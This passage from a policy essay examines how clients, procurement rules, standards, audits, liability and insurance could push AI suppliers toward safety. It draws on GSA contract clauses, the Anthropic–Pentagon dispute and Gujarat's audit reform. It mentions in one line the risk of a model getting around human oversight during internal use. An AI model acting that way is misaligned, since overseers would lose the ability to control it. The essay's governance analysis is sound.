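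The evidence in those two studies is weaker than this suggests. For *Mind The Gap* (2024), Schor, Norval and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design automated systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021, mostly in Europe. When asked what would help them make their systems more transparent, some mentioned "a clear demand from end user". They wanted such demand, but their answer doesn't show that it had already brought them any resources. Another participant thought users "don't actually care" about training material that would explain a system to them.

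The survey shows why visible demand from clients might help. When asked about obstacles to meeting a transparency standard, 24 of the 40 respondents mentioned a lack of time and 18 mentioned conflicting priorities. Interviewees also said they had no clear measure of transparency's value that they could use to convince their superiors. They would have one if a client refused to sign a contract without an explanation feature.

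The second study, *Explaining Machine Learning Practice* by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2024), observed work at one large financial services company. Lenders in many countries must give reasons when they turn people down, so customers' demands in finance may partly reflect the law. The same demands might have less influence in a lightly regulated business.

Banks also provide the clearest example in the study of downstream developers. One interviewee who built AI products for banks said that these clients put privacy first, and masked bank customers' personal details before feeding the data into a model. *AI Project and Deployment Risk* (2024), a study of 16 data science practitioners, likewise found that pressure from consumers and institutions helped get risks recognised and reduced. But it examined the risk that AI projects fail, which clients care about anyway.

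Frontier developers say that safety helps them sell to businesses. Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to large companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Fortune agrees that the emphasis on safety has helped Anthropic win such clients. But Amodei has an obvious interest in making this claim, and reliability is only part of safety, since a model that rarely makes mistakes in a client's spreadsheets could still help a hacker.

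Other evidence confirms that business clients watch their suppliers, though not necessarily for safety. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers' dislike of some of its models, concerns about how long it keeps their data, and a strong rival model from OpenAI. If that is right, clients reacted within months to quality and data handling, which affect them directly, and Anthropic's good reputation for safety didn't prevent this.

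### When clients raise standards

Clients are most likely to improve safety when they bear the harm themselves, can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and can switch to another supplier. A bank worried about its data leaking often meets all three conditions. It would lose money and customers in a leak, its security staff can check where the data goes, and it can choose a different supplier before signing. The retailer met the first condition for refunds it shouldn't have paid, but not for refunds it wrongly refused, which saved it money.

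Clients need to be able to tell safe products from unsafe ones because careful suppliers have higher costs. The economist George Akerlof explained the problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Suppose a safe refund agent costs $300,000 to supply and is worth $350,000 to a retailer, while an unsafe one costs $200,000 and is worth $220,000. If the retailer can't tell them apart and thinks half of the agents on sale are safe, it will pay at most the average value, $285,000. That is less than the safe agent costs to supply, so its supplier leaves the market and only unsafe agents remain. The safe supplier could stay only if the retailer believed that at least 62% of the agents were safe.

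A client can overcome this for faults it can test for. The retailer could run every bidder's agent on the same past cases, including some in poor English, and pay more for the one with fewer errors. It can't do the same for dangers inside the model, such as a hidden weakness that attackers might exploit next year. For those, it has to rely on the developer's word or someone else's inspection.

Switching can be expensive once a product is in place. If a safer agent would save a retailer $50,000 a year but cost $200,000 to connect to its systems, the retailer would take four years to recover the money and would probably keep its current product. A supplier that knows this has less reason to fix problems after the sale than before it.

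Easy switching isn't always good for safety, however, because suppliers compete on what clients can see. If clients can compare failure rates, suppliers compete to lower them, but if clients can compare only price and features, a supplier that spends money on invisible safeguards loses business faster. This may explain why competition between suppliers seems to help with reliability and privacy but does much less to reduce the severe risks that worry experts most.

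Even a well-informed client with many suppliers to choose from has little reason to pay for protecting strangers. Suppose a developer could screen its model's users for hackers, which would cost each of its 1,000 business clients $10,000 a year. The screening would cost $10 million in total and prevent $50 million of damage to hospitals, but each client would save $10,000 by moving to a rival that doesn't screen.

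Chakravorti faults Anthropic's prospectus for saying little about the risks to outsiders and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. Investors can demand information because the company wants their money. A hospital can also make demands of its own AI suppliers, but it has no contract with the developer whose model its attackers use.

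## What buyers could change through procurement

Procurement means the rules and contracts by which an organisation chooses and buys products. A client that worries about safety can refuse to buy until the supplier shows that its product works. Advocates of using procurement for safety argue that a large buyer can demand this evidence without waiting for a new law, and that the supplier will do the work to win the sale. They expect the supplier to then sell the safer version to everybody, because one version is cheaper to maintain than two.

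*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that buyers could influence AI companies through procurement. It cites the US military, whose suppliers adapt to its rules because of its $916 billion yearly budget, and Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules influence working conditions and product quality at their suppliers.

The argument depends on four conditions. First, the buyer has to matter to the supplier. By a common estimate, the Apollo program bought about 60% of the integrated circuits that American companies made in 1963, so chipmakers worked hard to meet its reliability rules. Second, the buyer needs requirements that it can check. A retailer can check whether a refund agent gets more than 2% of a set of old requests wrong, but not whether the supplier developed it "responsibly". Third, the buyer needs skilled staff to do the checking, and governments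 often lack them. In March 2025 the US government closed 18F, a team of technologists who helped federal agencies build and buy software. Fourth, the buyer has to be willing to refuse the purchase. A purchasing manager who needs the agent by November 1 may sign the contract in October whatever the tests show.

### The government's cars

The best precedent comes from the American car industry. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) reports that before 1966 carmakers thought safety hurt sales and that the public would not pay for it. They nearly always chose styling over safety when the two conflicted.

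Congress began with the cars that the government bought. *Public Law 88-515* (1964) gave the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, one year to publish safety standards for passenger vehicles, except combat vehicles. The standards would become binding a year and 90 days after publication, which gave carmakers time to prepare. GSA already had the power to write such standards, but according to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, it had asked only for equipment that manufacturers already offered.

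On June 30, 1965, GSA published a list of 17 devices for 1967 models, including seat belt anchorages, padded dashboards, impact-absorbing steering columns, and brakes with two independent systems. The following year, Time reported that General Motors would make collapsible steering columns and dual brakes standard on all its 1967 models. American Motors planned to buy the columns from General Motors, while Ford and Chrysler would fit their own versions. The government bought only a tiny share of the roughly nine million cars Americans bought each year, but private drivers got the equipment too.

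President Johnson signed a national car-safety law in September 1966. Congress gave the new safety agency only months to write its first standards, so the agency relied mainly on GSA's standards and a list from the carmakers. Of the 22 original standards for passenger cars that Bunch and Kubacki describe, 16 came at least partly from GSA. The steering column standard, for example, was a rewrite of GSA's.

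Much of the regulator's first rulebook therefore came from purchasing rules. It is less clear whether those rules made cars safer. Carmakers had already spent more than eight years developing steering columns that absorb impact, and their cars had most of the equipment in the first national standards before those standards applied. GSA may have chosen devices that were nearly ready and hurried them into production.

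The purchasing law probably also did little to get the national law passed. GSA's standards became binding in late September 1966, a few weeks after Johnson signed the national law, so Congress can't have been responding to their results. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress attributes public demand for action to an estimate of 49,000 road deaths in 1965 and to Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Members of Congress had also lost patience with the industry. According to *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, they noted that safety door latches became standard equipment only ten years after engineers had shown they were desirable and feasible.

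GSA soon reached the limits of its buying power. In 1968 its car buyer told a Senate subcommittee that the main problem was a $1,500 legal limit on the price of a new sedan. Walberg (1968) describes a lack of bids and a possible switch to compact cars. A buyer that demands more equipment but cannot pay for it may get no bids.

GSA also stopped setting standards ahead of the law once the national standards existed. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board urged it to go above the legal minimum again. GSA did something similar in the mid-1980s, when it bought about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, years before the law required airbags in every new car.

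AI buyers can require steps that experts already agree on, such as listing foreseeable misuses, much as GSA in 1965 required car safety devices that engineers had already developed. But anyone can see whether a car has a padded dashboard, while a buyer has to run an AI product many times to learn how often it fails.

### Rules for buying AI

Most American federal agencies follow *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. It requires them to test AI products before choosing one, as far as practicable, and to write contracts that let them keep testing afterwards, for example every quarter. For independent tests, agencies must use their own data, which should resemble real cases and be hidden from the supplier. Hiding the data is a good rule because a supplier that knows the questions can prepare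 its product for the test without making it better at the job.

Other parts of the memo are weaker. It encourages but does not require agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before installing a new version. That step would have caught the March update that made the retailer's agent refuse so many shoppers. The memo also exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. It exempts the intelligence agencies and AI in national security systems too, which leaves out some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI.

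GSA's March 2026 draft of a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would let agencies run their own automated tests on a product at any time and keep the tests secret. Suppliers would have to report incidents within 72 hours and, if they found that a change had weakened a product's safeguards, tell the agency within seven days. They would also have to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days to try a major new version before it replaced the old one. An agency could suspend the product until the supplier fixed any problems.

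The draft had two gaps. First, it took its definition of an incident from federal computer security law, which is mainly about break-ins and threats to data, so an AI agent that wrongly denied benefits to thousands of people might not count. Second, the supplier had to pay for removing its product only if the agency ended the contract because the product broke rules on truthfulness and political neutrality. If the agency removed a product that met those rules but was dangerous, the supplier would not have to pay.

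Suppliers objected, and GSA published a revision in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists concessions including a cap on removal costs, an exception for trade secrets, and a chance for suppliers to fix a problem before the agency ends the contract. GSA also changed the clause's title from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data within large language models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had serious complaints in August, including that the clause might exclude open-source AI.

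GSA issued the clause around October 1 without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19 and includes changes that industry groups had requested (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The clause went from first draft to binding in seven months, which is quick for a government, but a frontier developer may replace its best model in less time.

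European public bodies can use model contract clauses for AI, which a group of experts and public buyers updated in March 2025 with support from the European Commission. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, and a lighter version covers other AI. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and help the buyer explain decisions. The clauses are voluntary and leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer who adds only the clauses gets a list of duties without acceptance criteria or penalties.

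The European clauses are useful partly because they let a city that buys a high-risk AI system today demand by contract what the law will require later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the legal duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

In 2025 the engineers' association IEEE published standard 3119, a voluntary procedure for public bodies that buy AI. Buyers define the problem they want to solve, evaluate the supplier and the product separately, negotiate the contract and then monitor the results. This helps buyers who don't know what to ask, but they still have to decide for themselves how many mistakes to accept.

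### A weak clause and a strong one

The retailer's contract for its refund agent might contain this sentence: "The Supplier will provide a safe and responsible AI system in line with industry best practice." The retailer could rarely prove that the supplier had broken it. A strong clause attaches a number, a deadline or a consequence to each duty. Both versions below are invented.

| Term | Weak clause | Strong clause |
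|---|---|---|
| Required evidence | The Supplier follows industry best practice. | Before signing, the Supplier discloses the agent's error rates for fluent and poor English, and every fault it knows of. |
| Acceptance test | The Client may evaluate the agent. | The Client tests the agent on 2,000 requests in fluent English and 2,000 in poor English that the Supplier has not seen. More than 40 errors in either group is a failure. The Client repeats the test before any update to the model. |
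| Incident notice | The Supplier reports material problems promptly. | The Supplier reports any fault that may have affected 50 or more shoppers within 72 hours of finding it. |
| Right to audit | The Supplier answers reasonable questions. | The Client or its expert may inspect logs and test results twice a year. The Supplier obtains the same right from the model's developer. |
| Remedy | The parties discuss problems in good faith. | The Client may stop using and paying for the agent until it passes again. The Supplier compensates wrongly refused shoppers, and pays the Client $200,000 if it hid a known fault. |

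An agent that exceeds the error limit is less likely to pass a larger test by luck. Suppose the limit is 2% and an agent's true error rate is 3%. In a test of 500 requests, with ten errors allowed, it has about a 12% chance of passing. With 2,000 requests and 40 errors allowed, the chance is below 1%. An agent that gets 1.5% wrong would still pass the larger test about 97% of the time. If establishing the right answer to each request takes $3 worth of a clerk's time, preparing all 4,000 requests costs $12,000.

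The clause would also change the software firm's decision to keep quiet about poor English. In the earlier example, silence was worth $37,000 to the firm and honesty $28,000. With the same 10% chance of discovery, an extra payment of $200,000 for hiding a fault raises the firm's loss from $60,000 to $260,000 and reduces the value of silence to

0.5 × ($80,000 − 0.1 × $260,000) = $27,000

so the firm does slightly better by speaking up. The test can achieve the same without any payment. If it raises the chance of discovery above 40%, honesty pays even at the original cost of $60,000. This is the more dependable method, because the retailer doesn't have to prove what the supplier knew.

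But the retailer may not want the strong clause, because wrongful refusals save it money. A public body has more reason to insist on it, since the people its software wrongly refuses are citizens who can complain to their representatives and vote. The supplier may also be unable to deliver everything in the clause, because a small software firm can open its own records but can't make a frontier developer do the same.

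### What one contract is worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Spread evenly, the full amount would come to $25 million a quarter. Fortune reported from Anthropic's November filing that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. The contract's share of that was at most

$25 million ÷ $17,000 million ≈ 0.15%

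The contract's full $200 million is only slightly more than Anthropic earned in an average day that quarter. A year earlier, when the contract was new, the same $25 million was 1.8% of the company's $1.4 billion in quarterly revenue. The contract's share of revenue then fell to a twelfth of that because Anthropic's other sales grew so fast.

A small share of revenue can still pay for some safety work. If a buyer spends B a year and the supplier keeps a fraction m of that as profit, the supplier will meet a requirement that costs C a year when

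m × B > C

Suppose Anthropic keeps $40 million of a government contract worth $100 million a year. It would then accept an evaluation that costs it $10 million rather than lose the contract. But if the buyer also wanted a new model delayed by a week for more testing, and the delay cost 5% of a week's total revenue, or about $65 million, the company would rather lose the contract. On these invented figures, one large government client can get more evidence but cannot delay a release by even a week.

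Buyers could do much more together. Twenty such clients would bring in $2 billion a year, about 3% of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 rate, and $800 million in profit. That would outweigh a 12-week delay. If they also agreed to accept the same evaluation, the company would pay $10 million for it once instead of up to 20 times.

| Clients that would really refuse to buy | Profit at stake each year | Longest delay worth accepting |
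|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | Less than a week |
| 5 | $200 million | 3 weeks |
| 20 | $800 million | 12 weeks |

Such an alliance is hard to hold together, because each member would like the others to insist on safety while it gets the new model early. If a supplier expects 15 of the 20 members to give in, it will respond only to the other five. Private companies that agree to boycott a supplier may also break antitrust law. Federal agencies can act together more easily, because the General Services Administration already negotiates contracts that many of them use.

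The calculation also suggests that procurement will work better on software firms than on frontier developers. A contract for $250,000 is trivial to Anthropic, but it is 5% of the revenue of a firm with $5 million in sales. Such a firm can fix, or at least catch, many of the everyday failures that clients care about, such as an agent that can't handle poor English.

### When the buyer wants fewer limits

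A powerful buyer can also press a supplier to drop its safeguards. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. After they failed to agree, the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on military systems.

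Anthropic has had mixed results in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

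The Pentagon has a serious argument. An army that relies on a model needs to know that the supplier won't change or restrict it during an operation, and elected governments usually decide how to use the weapons they buy. But the same argument would apply to almost any supplier that keeps safeguards in its product and updates them. If a government can exclude a company because of those safeguards, suppliers who want its business will offer fewer.

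GSA's March draft would have given civilian agencies a similar advantage. It allowed them to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies, although the supplier did not have to retrain its model. The draft gave agencies strong rights to test AI products, but it would also have weakened some of the limits that suppliers put on those products.

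The dispute also shows that a government can cost a supplier far more than its contract is worth. Losing $100 million a year would hardly hurt Anthropic, but military contractors may have to avoid a designated supplier, and other clients may leave to be safe. If clients who provide 2% of Anthropic's revenue left, it would lose about $1.4 billion a year, 14 times the contract's annual value. Anthropic still held to its limits, but a smaller company might not have survived the same choice.

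### Bans on Chinese models

American politicians also want to use procurement to keep out Chinese AI. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The chairs called their use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

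Banning models by origin takes much less expertise than testing them, since an official needs to know only who made the model. Such a ban is partly justified by dangers that tests may miss, such as a hidden weakness that an attacker could use later. But a buyer can't tell from a model's origin how often it makes mistakes, and an American model could fail just as often as a banned one. A government that relied on such a ban could believe it had dealt with safety after addressing only one possible source of danger.

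According to the report, if American suppliers charge more because clients demand evidence in their contracts, some clients will download a free model instead. There is then no supplier under contract to report incidents or pay compensation, and the client has to do all the testing itself.

GSA's drafts ran into the same problem. The June version would extend a contractor's duties to everyone who supplied part of the system, including developers who had not signed the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The contractors' association PSC (2026) called these obligations unworkable for developers who let anyone download their models. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model. Putting the duty on the contractor that chose the model would be more realistic, because the contractor can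 at least test it.

### Small suppliers and paperwork

Moreira Tomei and colleagues concede that the cost of meeting a large buyer's rules can keep competitors out. This cost is often about the same for small and large companies. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, a supplier with $10 million in government sales spends 5% of that revenue on it, while a supplier with $1 million would spend half and probably stop bidding. PSC also warned that the burdens of GSA's clause could fall disproportionately on some companies. Having fewer bidders raises prices and makes it harder for the buyer to walk away, which it needs to be able to do in order to make safety demands.

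Buyers can avoid much of this by running the tests themselves. The retailer can use its $12,000 set of requests to test every bidder, so a start-up with a good agent can show that it works as cheaply as a large company can. Buyers can also set fewer requirements for lower-risk uses. Agencies already do this to some extent, since the 2025 memo has stricter requirements for AI that affects people's rights, safety or access to services.

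Paperwork requirements are hard to avoid, because officials can collect documents without knowing much about AI. But a requirement helps a buyer choose only if a careless supplier would find it harder to meet than a careful one. Any supplier can produce a written policy on responsible AI for $5,000, so the buyer learns nothing about the product from it. A hidden test of 2,000 requests is more useful, because it passes nearly all agents that err 1.5% of the time and rejects nearly all that err 3% of the time. A government that can afford only a few AI specialists will probably achieve more by having them build such tests than by having them read suppliers' policies.

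### Risks before any sale

Procurement applies to a product only when somebody wants to buy it, which is too late to prevent the theft of an unreleased model or harm from a developer's internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model can do harm even if its developer never uses it in a product for outsiders. Acceptance tests would not catch this harm, because buyers would have no product to test.

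A buyer could instead set conditions for the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buying AI require audits of frontier developers, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defense. They also want governments to insist that these developers have explicit insurance for AI risks. A developer would then have to show how it protects its unreleased models before it could sell its released ones.

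This would work only if the developer valued the sales more than its secrecy and speed, and judging by the sums above, few clients could make it do so alone. Most clients also have little reason to try, because they would pay part of the cost while others got most of the benefit.

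## What standards, audits, liability and insurance could change

Buyers can influence only the products they consider buying, and few will pay to protect strangers. Standards, audits, liability and insurance can affect a company whoever its buyers are. A standard describes what a careful company should do, and an audit checks whether the company does it. Liability makes the company pay for harm after it happens. Insurance replaces that uncertain future cost with a yearly premium.

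### Standards for companies and standards for products

The best-known AI standards concern how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify that the company does all this. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers similar ground but offers no certificate. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations using the framework should specify why they are developing a system, who has a stake in it and which settings will matter. Neither document limits how much harm a product may do.

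A product standard does set a limit. Under the American standard for motorcycle helmets, the acceleration of the dummy head inside the helmet must not exceed 400 times that of gravity in a drop test. A helmet that exceeds the limit fails, even if the factory keeps good records.

A company can meet the first kind of standard while selling an unsafe product. Suppose the software firm that sells the refund agent writes a policy that allows errors in 5% of cases. It tests the agent every quarter, finds an error rate of 4%, records the result and has its managers review it. The firm has identified a risk, set a limit and stayed within it, so an auditor can certify its management system. But at that rate the agent makes 8,000 errors on 200,000 requests a year, and the retailer can tolerate only 1,000.

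The certificate is still useful to the retailer, because a firm that tests every quarter would probably have noticed that the March update made the agent worse. But the retailer needs to know whether the firm's error rate is low, and the certificate shows only that the firm knows what the rate is.

Product standards for AI are easiest to write for particular uses, such as handling refunds or reading X-rays, because people can agree on what counts as an error. A general-purpose model has no single use, and nobody yet knows how to translate its test scores into a chance of disaster. A standard for frontier models could more easily set minimum requirements for individual safeguards, such as how long it should take a skilled team to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack.

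### How a voluntary standard gains force

Laws often refer to standards that companies could otherwise ignore. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A Texas law gives some protection to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially follows NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar one.

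The EU goes further by presuming that a high-risk AI system that meets an official European standard also meets the parts of the AI Act the standard covers. But the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for writing these standards. They are producing a new quality management standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, because the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own objectives. Relying on standards made the AI Act easier to write, but the delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

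Courts can also give force to a standard. An American company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone is harmed as a result, and courts often look to industry standards to decide what is reasonable. Kierans and colleagues argue that NIST's framework may therefore already carry legal weight, although no law requires companies to follow it.

Following common practice does not always protect a company. In 1932 an American court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. The same judge, Learned Hand, later put the reasoning into a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

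B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Preparing the retailer's test of 4,000 refund requests would have cost $12,000. Shoppers lost $324,000 when the agent wrongly refused them. Even if the chance of such a failure had been only 10%, the expected loss was $32,400, so by this reasoning the retailer should have paid for the test.

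Insurers can give companies a reason to follow a standard before anyone gets hurt, by charging less to those that comply or refusing to cover those that don't. A small firm that wouldn't otherwise adopt ISO/IEC 42001 may do so to get a policy.

### What the law requires of frontier developers

Several laws now impose duties on the largest developers:

| Law | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
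| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

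The EU's strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, evaluate their models and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

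The EU can impose much larger fines than New York. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its current rate.

Large developers may end up following the strictest rule everywhere, because one set of procedures is simpler than several. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, addresses both California's law and the EU's. But for models that the company uses only internally, the framework covers only risks that come from a model getting around human oversight.

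Most of these duties also let the developer write its own safety framework. Enforcing a framework achieves little if it contains few firm promises, and the median framework scored only 18% in 2025. A legal duty to follow the framework could even make it vaguer, since a company that promises to pause at a specific threshold can break the law by continuing, and it can avoid that risk by writing that it "may consider" pausing. Illinois goes furthest by requiring outside audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state to do so.

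### Certification and workplace injuries

It is too early to know whether certified AI companies cause less harm, but there is evidence from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it prescribed procedures and set no maximum number of injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces.

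Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than similar ones that didn't. To separate that existing difference from the effect of certification, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with comparable uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed over time. They estimated that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%.

This suggests that procedures alone can make people safer. But the method can't rule out that a factory sought certification because a new manager had started to take safety seriously. Employers also supplied the injury figures, and those with a certificate to protect may report fewer minor cases. The result may not hold everywhere either, since certification did not clearly reduce injuries at six companies in Iran.

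Applying the result to AI also assumes that developers have a similar incentive to fix the hazards they find. Workplace injuries cost the employer money through lost working time and higher insurance premiums, so a manager has a reason to fix a known hazard. A frontier developer that finds its model could help attack a hospital has less to gain from acting on it. ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, may be a closer comparison because pollution mostly harms outsiders. Studies of its effect on emissions have had mixed results.

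### The Gujarat experiment

A certificate or an audit is reliable only if the auditor is honest. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire outside auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. But the factories chose and paid the auditors. The average price was about 24,000 rupees ($510), although a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000. Many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

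*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other 233 were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements for a random 20% of visits, usually within about a week. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

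Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for particles in smoke fell just below the legal limit. When the engineers repeated the measurements, only 19% did. Auditors under the old system wrongly passed 29% of readings, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the same research. The reform reduced that share by 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully on factories the researchers had assigned to them than on factories that had hired them. The problem was therefore mainly the incentives, not a lack of skill or a few dishonest people.

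J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the factories responded by cutting pollution by 28%. Water pollution fell mostly at the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

More frequent inspections did much less, since better information helps only when a company expects consequences. In a parallel experiment, the regulator's own teams increased their visits from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Factories received more warnings but hardly any additional costly penalties, and preliminary results showed no statistically significant drop in pollution.

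The reform cost only about $580 a year per factory. Duflo and colleagues valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per factory but could not rule out a benefit of zero. They also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study.

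### Auditors for AI companies

Frontier developers are in much the same position as Gujarat's factories were before the reform. They usually grant outside assessors access through individual contracts, and Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can strongly influence what assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. The rules for OpenAI's new on-site assessments sensibly cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Gujarat's old system also restricted auditors, who needed a new licence every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, yet they still misreported pollution.

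A hypothetical example shows why it matters who chooses the auditor. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from an AI developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A critical report has a 60% chance of losing the client, an expected loss of $3 million. A falsely favorable report would cost the auditor $10 million if anyone found out. The auditor is therefore better off financially being honest only if the chance of discovery exceeds 30%. If a public body assigned and paid the auditor instead, a critical report would cost it nothing, and even a 1% chance of discovery would make honesty the better choice.

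A public body could collect a fee from each large developer, assign auditors by lottery and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The cost would be trivial for these companies. Illinois has until 2028 to decide how its audits will work, so now is a good time to choose such a system.

Such a scheme would be harder to run than Gujarat's. The state had many licensed auditors, while only a handful of organisations can now assess frontier models. If four auditors serve five developers, assigning them by lottery adds little randomness. Some findings would also be harder to check than smoke measurements, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's board takes warnings seriously. A second team could still repeat tests of the model, provided that the developer preserves the version the first team tested. Some assessors are nonprofits with strong reputations, which may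 make them less likely to slant their reports. Duflo and colleagues suspect this is true of Gujarat's larger auditors, which are mostly nonprofits. But even an assessor that takes no money depends on the developer for access unless the law guarantees it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so anyone relying on a clean report in 2028 would still have to place some trust in the developer. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a new model can make a report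 out of date within days.

They recommend a body to oversee the auditors, like the one Congress created in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. This would help catch bad audits, but American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, so that reform left in place the conflict of interest that mattered most in Gujarat. A similar conflict contributed to unreliable ratings from credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose debt they rate. By mid-2009, about 80% of one kind of complex security that Standard & Poor's had given its top rating in 2005 to 2007 had fallen below investment grade.

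Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess or insure AI, such as Apollo Research, METR and the AI Underwriting Company. They would gain from mandatory audits, but they also know better than most how little outsiders currently see.

### Safety cases in practice

A safety case gives an auditor something to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an argument that the company can defend about using the system in one particular setting. The company makes a claim, explains its reasoning and supplies evidence for each step.

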